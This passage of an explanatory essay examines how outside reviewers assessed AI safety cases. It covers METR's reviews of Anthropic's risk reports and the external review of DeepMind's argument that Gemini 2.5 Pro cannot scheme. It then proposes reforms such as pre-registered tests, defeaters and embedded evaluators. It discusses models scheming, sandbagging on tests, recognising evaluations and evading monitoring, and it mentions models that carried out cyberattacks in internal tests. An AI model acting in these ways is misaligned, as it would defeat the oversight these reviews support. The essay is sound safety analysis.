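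For each of the two February reports, METR published one review of the original and another of a revised version that Anthropic was expected to release. It recommends that readers use the review of the original. Otherwise a company could publish a weak argument, correct it after a reviewer complained, and leave readers thinking it had been sound from the start.

### The August report on misalignment

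By August 2026, Anthropic was presenting its misalignment assessment as eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review for METR "relatively lightweight" because they had only the company's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change any conclusions.

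The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

If the risk is low mainly because models lack ability, there is less reason for reassurance each time a company trains a more capable one. In the pilot, METR had also relied partly on the models' limited ability. Anthropic's models improved greatly over the following ten months, but METR's confidence in the other parts of the argument does not seem to have grown enough to compensate.

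Anthropic's support for one of its eight claims shows how hard such an argument is to evaluate. The company concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons, but each supports only a weaker statement. For example, experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", and experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour make it "somewhat unlikely".

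Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance of hidden misalignment before anyone looks at the evidence, and that each of four reasons halves the odds. If the reasons are independent, the chance falls to about 1.5%. But if all four depend on models not recognising tests, and models do recognise them, the reasons count for little and the chance stays close to 20%. Anthropic says one limitation of the argument is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

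Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and some of these made them think that its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might help someone evade the monitoring, but doing so leaves readers of the public version more reassured than readers of the full one.

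### Nearly twice as fast

METR's most in-depth review was about the pace of research at Anthropic. The company's threshold for automated research depends largely on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning, so a model can cross it while the immediate risk of catastrophe is still low.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested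 that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The choice of words can matter a lot. Suppose an assessor estimates a speed-up of 1.97, and the errors in such estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 47%. In Anthropic's case the chance should have been lower, because the company thought its estimate was probably too high. But someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" might have put the chance close to zero.

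This is the clearest published comparison between what a company told the public about a threshold and what it wrote privately. Anthropic's private best guess was also that it had not reached a factor of two, so the public statement does not quite amount to distortion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also reports that the company publicly admitted it was less confident in this assessment. The public wording was accurate but left out how close the call was. When a threshold is all-or-nothing, a company can report which side it thinks it is on without mentioning that it is very close to the threshold.

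On 5 November, METR published its view that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), arguing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold as its policy defined it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted findings. That same week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. Its models improved between August and November, so the later statement does not prove that the earlier one was wrong.

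METR based its view on unusually close access to Anthropic. Brinsa reports that from 12 August to 29 October the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. By a subjective estimate, AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by then.

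Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and it is also about safety, since Anthropic wants the industry to slow down. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

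The published figure came from an index that combines many AI tests. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis of the index gave a speed-up of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as implying that it has a stronger argument but was allowed to show only part of it. The public is therefore debating a number that METR relied on less than the evidence it couldn't publish. The number resembles one chosen because it is easy to defend, although METR did not choose it to protect itself.

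METR reviewed the August report twice, on different terms. Anthropic could veto the whole misalignment review, but METR saw relatively little for it and Anthropic removed nothing. For the research review, METR saw a great deal and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Those redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. Companies may always want to redact more when they show reviewers more. If so, better access makes the reviewers' judgement more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

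### A rating that moved against the company

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, three months before it sold shares to the public. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also cites greater uncertainty as a reason, and reports that Anthropic became less confident in its "low" rating for automated research.

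Raising the rating counts against the idea that companies only ever play down risk, because assessors at Anthropic would have left it alone if they had always chosen the most convenient answer. But they would have raised it whether they wanted to be accurate or to avoid criticism, since Anthropic had already disclosed the incidents and "very low" would have been difficult to defend to anyone who had read about them.

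Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" risk does not require it to pause or delay anything under its current policy. Anthropic doesn't attach a number to either phrase, so readers can't tell whether it thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

The August report shows other signs of candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept quiet, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources and a production training run in which the company directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes many objections without changing its conclusions.

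This habit could be defensive bolstering, if Anthropic mentions the objections mainly to show that it considered them. It could also be reasonable, since an objection can be correct but too small to change a rating as broad as "low". Readers can't tell which without knowing how much each objection changed the estimate.

### Could Gemini scheme?

The most detailed review of another company's argument concerns Google DeepMind. In 2025, the company published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

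- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both situational awareness and stealth. It would have to understand its own circumstances, such as how people were monitoring it, and be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans.
- Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

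The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most companies do and for publishing its tests. But they found that the safety case left some basic terms undefined, including "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and had left it to society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

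The case was also unclear about what system it covered. DeepMind wrote that it applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that people might attach to it. DeepMind did not explain what would make the case expire either. This matters because the company is working to improve some of the abilities that could make scheming dangerous, since they are also useful to customers.

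The most serious criticism concerned the first part of DeepMind's argument, which was that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. The closest they found was a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company.

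The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, the damage came from one change to a powerful system that got past the usual checks, even though nobody was hiding anything.

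Knight Capital is a weak example by the reviewers' own standard, since its loss was less than half of their $1 billion minimum and nobody died. CrowdStrike far exceeds that minimum, but it might not count as severe under DeepMind's broader description. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, whereas its argument concerned deliberate sabotage. That would only partly answer the reviewers, because if an honest mistake can get past the checks, so could a harmful change that a model disguised as one. The model would not need to hide the sabotage for long, because the damage would be done before anyone investigated.

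If the first part of the argument fails, the test results matter much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro might be as bad at stealth as DeepMind's tests suggest and still be able to cause severe harm with a single bad change. Careful testing can't fix this, just as perfectly checking the 737 MAX's software against its specification could not have made the specification safe.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model or had written it only as exploratory research. If it was research, its gaps are less alarming, because researchers often publish a rough first attempt so that others can improve it. The gaps are also weak evidence about accountability pressure if the authors had no release to defend. If DeepMind relied on the safety case, the undefined terms are a much more serious fault. DeepMind may also have had definitions and hazard analyses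 that it didn't publish, so its own assessment may not have had the same gaps as the paper.

### Why weak arguments are not proof of defensiveness

The reviews show that companies sometimes claim more than their published evidence supports, but not why. Barrett and colleagues begin from the view that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can affect developers who write their own safety cases, but they don't test whether this happened at DeepMind.

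One rival explanation is that the science is hard. Nobody has a reliable way to find out whether a capable model has hidden aims, so even a disinterested team would write an argument with gaps. METR, which faces the same difficulty, reports that much of the redacted evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers were as uncertain as Anthropic's about how to combine them.

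The mistakes that reviewers found mostly made the risk look too low. If difficulty alone were responsible, we might expect some to make it look too high. But any weak step in an argument for low risk will look like wishful thinking, because every step points towards low risk. Likewise, a reviewer who examined an argument that a model was dangerous would mostly find reasons to think it was safer.

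Factual errors and differences between versions are better evidence. METR found three that bear on this question: the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no", the withheld examples that made its monitoring look worse, and the private remark that a doubling was plausible. All three made the public account more reassuring. If such discrepancies were equally likely to go either way, all three would do so one time in eight. That is suggestive at most, especially since METR was looking for overconfidence and the three cases are not much alike.

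Reviewers are also under pressure. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on access that the company can withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. By comparison, accountants would normally have to step aside from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

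These ties make METR's five agreements harder to interpret. A reviewer who wanted to keep a company's goodwill might accept the main conclusion and put the criticism in the details, but so would an honest reviewer if the risk was low and the argument was weak. METR's bluntness is some evidence of honesty, since few reviewers trying to please a company would write that they would probably have rejected its conclusion on the evidence it gave. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up research substantially, so its November finding went against its earlier view. But METR has not yet rejected any of Anthropic's overall ratings, so we don't know what either side would do if it did.

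Anthropic also chose METR, and the terms of the October review would have let Anthropic stop publication. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms. Even so, the public can count only published reviews. It might never hear about a review that a company vetoed, or about a stricter reviewer that a company decided not to invite.

The reviews also do not allow a fair comparison between companies. METR found so much to criticise partly because Anthropic let it examine private versions of its reports. Barrett and colleagues could review DeepMind's case only because the company had released it, and they want every developer to do the same. A company that publishes no argument gives reviewers nothing to criticise, however weak its reasoning is. If customers and regulators judge companies by the number of faults reviewers find, the most open companies will have a reason to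 publish less.

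## How can a safety case be designed so that scrutiny makes it more accurate?

Reviewers at METR and those who examined DeepMind's case mostly received finished arguments, often for models already in use. By then the authors had a position to defend. The experiments on accountability suggest changing when authors commit themselves, what they must write down, who questions them and what happens if the answer is unwelcome. Nobody seems to have compared safety cases written with and without these changes, so the argument for each change depends on laboratory studies, other fields and a little recent experience at AI companies.

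### Fix the tests before seeing the results

Safety assessors can commit to a method early without committing to a conclusion. For example, a team can write down which trial result would count as dangerous without saying which result it expects. The distinction matters because, in a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who expected to defend an opinion thought about it less openly once they had recorded it.

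Scientists do something similar with registered reports. Researchers send a journal their hypothesis and methods before collecting data. Reviewers can still improve the study at this stage, and if they approve it, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

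Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, often because somebody doubts the original result. But a 96% success rate is too high to believe, since small studies often fail to support even a correct hypothesis. Ordinary papers probably leave out many failures or present them as successes.

Registered reports prevent researchers from adjusting their analysis after seeing the data, and let them publish without a positive result. An AI company can copy the first change but not the second, because it will still earn less from a model that fails its tests than from one that passes. We should therefore expect a smaller benefit than in psychology.

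Suppose the team in the invented chatbot trial described earlier had agreed beforehand to add filters unless the 95% confidence interval ruled out a 15-percentage-point improvement in novices' success rate. Nine of 20 novices succeeded with the chatbot, compared with five of 20 who used a search engine. The team leader reported no statistically significant difference, but the interval included improvements of up to about 49 points, so the company would have had to add the filters.

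If the team had written the rule first, they would also have seen that the trial was too small. With 20 people in each group, a chatbot that gave no help would have had about a one in five chance of passing. To raise that chance to 80%, the team would have needed about 130 people in each group. A product manager who wanted the filters off would then have had a reason to pay for a larger trial.

Fixed tests can go out of date within months. A new model may pass all of them, as Claude Opus 4.6 nearly did, or have a dangerous ability that none of them covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper recommends stating the conditions under which a finding holds and withdrawing the finding automatically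 when any condition is no longer met.

A test plan could have an expiry date for the same reason. The team could still amend the plan before then if it recorded the date, the reason and which results it had already seen. An amendment made after the results arrive may be sensible, but reviewers would know to examine it closely. A record like this would have helped outsiders judge Anthropic's late decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard.

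### Write the doubts into the argument

People tend to look for objections to their own views when they don't know what their audience thinks. Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby promote, makes this search part of writing a safety case, so that it depends less on the writers' state of mind.

A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. At every step, it also has to explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. For example, "the model cannot cause severe harm" might depend on "the model cannot hide sabotage" and "the model's mistakes cannot cause severe harm". The safety case would then have to explain why the model could not cause severe harm in any other way.

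The authors and their reviewers next search the argument for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step if true. "The model may have recognised the test" is a defeater for a claim based on good behaviour in tests. The authors can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or narrow the claim. If a doubt remains, they have to say how much risk it leaves and why that is acceptable. They finish when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion, a state that Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence.

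Listing limitations at the end of a report is much less demanding. DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own safety case and still thought the case would hold for the near future. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind did not estimate how much risk these defeaters left or explain why it accepted that risk.

Doubts that look manageable one at a time can be serious together. A counter-case combines them into a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. The DeepMind reviewers wrote three, and in one they disputed the comparison between AI models and human employees under ordinary oversight. A model can work faster than an employee and produce more than people can check, and many copies of it may make the same mistake at once. The people checking may also be tired, rushed or too trusting of automated work. Writing a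 counter-case follows Leveson's advice to look for danger and gives the safety case's authors a definite argument to answer.

Assurance 2.0 also assesses how strongly the evidence favours a claim over its denial. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. Approval by the invented review described earlier, which approved 99% of safe designs and 95% of dangerous ones, had a ratio of only 1.04. Some people use the logarithm of the ratio so that they can add the values for independent pieces of evidence.

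Suppose the claim is that a model lacks the skill to sabotage code without being noticed, and an assessor initially gives this a 50% probability. The model then fails all 20 sabotage tasks. The assessor thinks a model without the skill would fail them all 95% of the time, and a model with the skill only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, which raises the probability of the claim from 50% to about 90%.

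A reviewer then raises a defeater. The model might have the skill but fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If the assessor thinks a skilled model would do this 40% of the time, the chance that a skilled model fails every task becomes:

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46

The ratio falls to about 2.1. To deal with the defeater, the testers train the model intensively on similar tasks, which makes sandbagging harder, and it still fails them all. The assessor now thinks a skilled model would sandbag only 5% of the time. The table shows the effect on the claim:

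| Chance that a skilled model sandbags | Chance that a skilled model fails every task | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model lacks the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 40% | 46% | 2.1 | 67% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.6 | 87% |

The calculation also helps the testers decide what to do next. Suppose they had ignored the defeater and run many more tasks, so that a skilled model trying its best would fail them all only 1% of the time. The probability of the claim would have risen only from 67% to 70%, because a sandbagging model would fail the extra tasks too.

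These inputs are guesses, but a ratio calculated from them could easily look precise enough to defend. The DeepMind reviewers declined to publish their ratios because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead, they used five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked top human-level stealth in real use. The two team members who did this work found it a useful discipline, but not one whose results they could use directly.

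Assurance 2.0 takes time, and authors who want to look thorough can misuse it by listing 50 weak defeaters and refuting them all, which would be defensive bolstering in a stricter format. Outsiders should therefore supply some of the doubts, and the authors should say which ones would change their conclusion. The evidence for the method also comes partly from its inventors, since Bloomfield helped write the review of DeepMind's case. The review found important gaps, but six capable people might have found many of them with another method.

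### Choose reviewers whose conclusions are hard to predict

In laboratory studies, people who knew their audience's view often simply moved towards it. A board that wants to launch is therefore a poor first audience for a safety case, even if it is well informed, because the people writing the case know which answer the board hopes to hear and the board can influence their careers.

A reviewer who always objects is also predictable. Authors who expect rejection whatever they write may stop listening, or may defend themselves harder, as insecure administrators facing a sceptical board did in Fox and Staw's study. The DeepMind reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to find flaws but less clearly a good way to reach a balanced verdict. A company could ask one team to write the counter-case and other people to judge between it and the safety case.

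The people writing a safety case should find it hard to guess what its reviewers will conclude. A company could agree on a pool of qualified reviewers, and an outside body could draw names from it after the writers had fixed their test plan. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

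*Lessons from External Review* recommends that reviewers separately work out how the system could cause harm, and which parts of the argument are weakest, before they read the developer's answers or discuss the case with each other. Otherwise a confident developer or colleague may decide what everyone looks for.

Authors will probably learn to predict a reviewer they meet repeatedly. METR has accepted Anthropic's overall rating five times, so people at Anthropic might reasonably expect it to accept the next one. New reviewers would be less predictable, but they would need weeks to understand the company's systems, and few organisations currently have the skills. Using new reviewers may also help only modestly, since expecting an audience with unknown views made people's thinking only slightly more complex in the 1989 experiment.

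### Give the finding consequences without dictating it

The people writing a safety case have to conclude that the system is safe enough, or they have no safety case. If the launch depends on it, everyone involved has a reason to keep improving the argument until it passes. Suppose a company requires a safety case showing that the risk is below 0.5%, and the evidence supports an estimate of 4%. The writers then need further evidence that they would be about eight times as likely to see if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If nobody knows how to get such evidence, they can give up, or they can persuade themselves that their existing evidence is stronger than it looks.

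A risk report makes it easier for its writers to be accurate, since they can simply state a risk estimate of 4%. This was Karnofsky's reason for preferring risk reports to automatic pauses. One objection is that managers could ignore a finding that has no consequences and launch the model anyway. Over time, the writers might also take less care because nothing depends on their estimate.

One compromise is to make the required precautions increase gradually with the reported risk. In the earlier model of a risk report, an assessor believed a risk was 20% but reported 8.75%, avoiding the extra month of testing that the company required above 10%. Suppose the company instead required a day and a half of extra testing for every percentage point of risk. The honest report would lead to 30 days of testing and the distorted one to about 13, so the distortion would shorten the extra testing but no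 longer eliminate it.

A gradual rule limits the damage from each distortion but gives more people a small reason to distort. Under the sharp threshold, an assessor gains from lowering the figure only if that moves it below 10%, whereas under the gradual rule, removing a point from any estimate saves a day and a half.

It may help more to have assessors estimate the risk and someone else decide what to do about it and publish the reasons. A chief executive could still launch with an estimated risk of 4%, but would have to defend that choice openly and could not rely on an assessor to lower the number first. This moves much of the pressure from the estimate to the policy decision, which outsiders can debate more easily. However, assessors will still feel some pressure if they know that a high estimate will embarrass the person who pays them.

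### Score forecasts that events can settle

In the ten-month forecasting tournament, people judged on accuracy did slightly better than people judged on process. Companies could likewise judge assessors on how accurately they forecast the smaller events suggested earlier, such as outsiders getting around a model's filters. Assessors could also record how likely they think it is that an AI agent will use a password it was not given, or that an outside reviewer will find a serious danger missing from the safety case.

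Suppose two assessors make forecasts for four such events. The first gives each event a 5% chance and the second gives each a 30% chance. One of the four then happens. With the Brier score described earlier, where lower is better, the results are:

- First assessor: (1.805 + 3 × 0.005) / 4 = 0.455
- Second assessor: (0.98 + 3 × 0.18) / 4 = 0.38

The first assessor did worse, but this could easily be bad luck. If each event had a 5% chance, at least one of the four would happen about 19% of the time. If the same assessor gave a 5% chance to each of 40 unrelated events and ten happened, luck would be a very poor explanation, because the chance of that would be below one in ten thousand. Managers should therefore wait for a long record before rewarding or blaming anyone.

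Someone other than the assessors should choose which events to forecast, so that the assessors can't pick easy ones. The assessors should also state which precautions each forecast assumes. For example, an assessor could forecast a 40% chance of a break-in with the current filters and a 10% chance with stronger ones. The company would then score only the forecast for the filters it used.

An outsider could store these forecasts under seal, along with the dated private estimates of risk described earlier. If a private estimate differed greatly from the published figure, the outsider could ask the assessors why. The gap alone would not prove distortion, because people may change their minds for good reasons.

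Good scores on small events are still weak evidence about catastrophes. And if managers use the scores to rank staff, people may stop sharing what they know with colleagues they are competing with.

### Let reviewers in before the decision

Reviewers who arrive early can question people before those people have a conclusion to defend. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It wants to narrow the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

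*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, details of model architecture and confidential communications with lawyers. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

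These terms are better than those of the misalignment review that METR published in the same month, which Anthropic could have stopped. They also let evaluators raise questions earlier. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, says embedded evaluators can watch models during training and follow the decisions about how to build and release them. An evaluator who asks a difficult question during training is much more likely to change the outcome than one who reads the finished report.

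METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating gives some idea of what this access can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators reached a conclusion that outsiders could not have, but Anthropic's redactions make it hard for anyone else to check.

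A committee of British MPs asked for the full version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, repeating the company's worry about helping its competitors. White also called the difficulty of checking METR's work a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would address the worry about competitors but would still leave scientists and the public unable to check the findings.

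Embedded reviewers may also come to see things as the company does, because they share its offices, depend on its staff for information and may want to be invited back. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Those examiners had legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, as Gyges pointed out.

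METR relies on donations and says it discloses conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. Rotating embedded staff would also help keep evaluation independent, as would a second group outside the company that never shares an office with its employees. But rotation loses some of the knowledge that made embedding worthwhile. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

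### Publish evidence before auditing conclusions

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of the talk about auditing safety claims is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk. An auditor who certified such a claim would mostly be adding another opinion to the company's. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence, and to publish as much of it as they can, before anyone tries to certify conclusions.

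Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, sees three benefits. Companies could learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them, which is hard to do privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

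The experiments on accountability suggest that publishing the evidence has another benefit. The audience is large and holds many different views, so authors can't prepare by adopting one person's views.

Publishing the evidence behind an estimate lets readers disagree with it. METR's main estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in research, based on Anthropic's models, fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR published both figures and two possible explanations: the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do. Readers who saw only "about twice as fast" could not have asked which explanation was right.

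Brundage and colleagues, who include several METR staff, are more optimistic about confidential audits. They argue that publication alone can't justify trust, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders need experts to interpret the rest. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own report on a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

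The two proposals could work together if evaluators with full access checked the secret evidence and told readers how much of the conclusion depended on it. But companies can buy audits much more easily than scientific understanding. If they pay for audits while researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger, they may get approvals that reassure everyone but reveal little, as QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod did.

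### When honest doubts end up in court

Nearly every proposal so far asks people to write down doubts, but lawyers may advise them not to. If a company records a 5% chance of a serious accident, launches anyway and the accident happens, the victims can use the record to argue that the company knew of the danger. In the economist Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), nearly 500 people acted as jurors in invented cases. They tended to punish a company more severely if it had carefully weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before rejecting it.

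These jurors read short summaries and did not sit through real trials. But if a company's lawyers expect real juries to react the same way, they may ask staff to discuss risks only by phone, or to send written doubts through the legal department, even if the company has never lost such a case. At Anthropic, involving the legal department could also keep those doubts out of METR's published findings, because confidential communications with lawyers are one of the agreed categories for redaction.

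Silence is risky too, because investors can sue over material omissions. A dated record of how the company reached its estimate would also help it use the good-faith defence in the California and New York laws. The same document could therefore help a company in a case brought by a regulator but hurt it in one brought by accident victims.

Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by limiting how courts use safety documents, but a broad limit would let careless companies avoid paying for harm. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower protections for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, without removing anyone's liability entirely. These would protect reviewers but may do little for an employee who is the first to raise a concern in an email.

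### A schedule for one release

The following invented schedule combines these choices for the chatbot described earlier. The company starts in the last weeks of training, before anyone has results to defend.

| When | Who | What they commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Safety team | A list of dangers, the tests for each, the meaning of every possible result and the precaution it would require |
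| Week 1 | Chief executive | No announced launch date and no stated preference until the decision |
| Week 2 | Outside reviewer | Written criticism of the plan, after which an outside record-keeper stores the final version |
| Week 3 | Five assessors, separately | Sealed risk estimates, and forecasts for 20 smaller events chosen by the record-keeper |
| Weeks 4–9 | Testers and embedded evaluators | The agreed tests, with a dated log of every change |
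| Week 10 | The same five assessors | New sealed estimates, made before they discuss the results |
| Weeks 10–11 | Safety team and a separate critical team | A safety case with its defeaters, and a counter-case |
| Weeks 12–14 | Six outside reviewers drawn from a pool | Their own lists of dangers, then a verdict on both arguments |
| Week 15 | Chief executive | A decision, with written reasons for any departure from the plan or the verdict |
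| Release day | Company | Publication of the evidence, the verdict, an explanation of any redactions and the conditions under which the approval holds |
| 30 and 90 days later | Record-keeper | Scores for the forecasts, and a comparison of the sealed estimates with the published ones |

The board receives the safety case, the counter-case and the verdict together in week 15, before the chief executive decides. If it saw the safety case alone in week 11, the authors might learn of its enthusiasm while they were still writing.

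Three weeks is a tight limit for the outside review. The DeepMind reviewers needed about four person-months, or roughly three weeks of full-time work for six people. That schedule would leave little room for several rounds of questions and answers, and other reviews have taken longer. For example, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research on 8 May. A company could save time by having the same outsiders assess its general practices at regular intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took this approach, covering whole companies over a fixed period instead of single models before release.

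The schedule would still be expensive, because a company that finishes training in week 3 would wait about three months to sell the finished product, and a competitor that skips these steps could launch first. A company might reasonably reserve the full schedule for models much more capable than earlier ones and use a shorter version for small updates. It would have to define "much more capable" in advance, or that judgement would come under the same pressure as its other judgements.

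Suppose the team runs its trial with 130 novices in each group and teaches everyone in the chatbot group to break their requests into small questions. In week 9, 44 novices in the chatbot group succeed, compared with 33 in the search engine group. The difference is not statistically significant, and a team leader who had promised a launch might have ended the analysis there. But the results are compatible with an improvement of up to about 20 percentage points. The plan from week 1 requires filters unless the trial rules out an improvement of 15 points, so the company adds them.

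The safety case then has to show that the filters work. The critical team points out that the testers tried only English requests, and the outside reviewers agree that this defeater could change the conclusion. The chief executive delays the launch by two weeks while testers try other languages. The company then releases the chatbot, but the approval covers only the tools it has at launch. Two months later, engineers connect the chatbot to software that plans laboratory experiments. The approval lapses, and the safety team has to write a new test plan before customers can use the connection.
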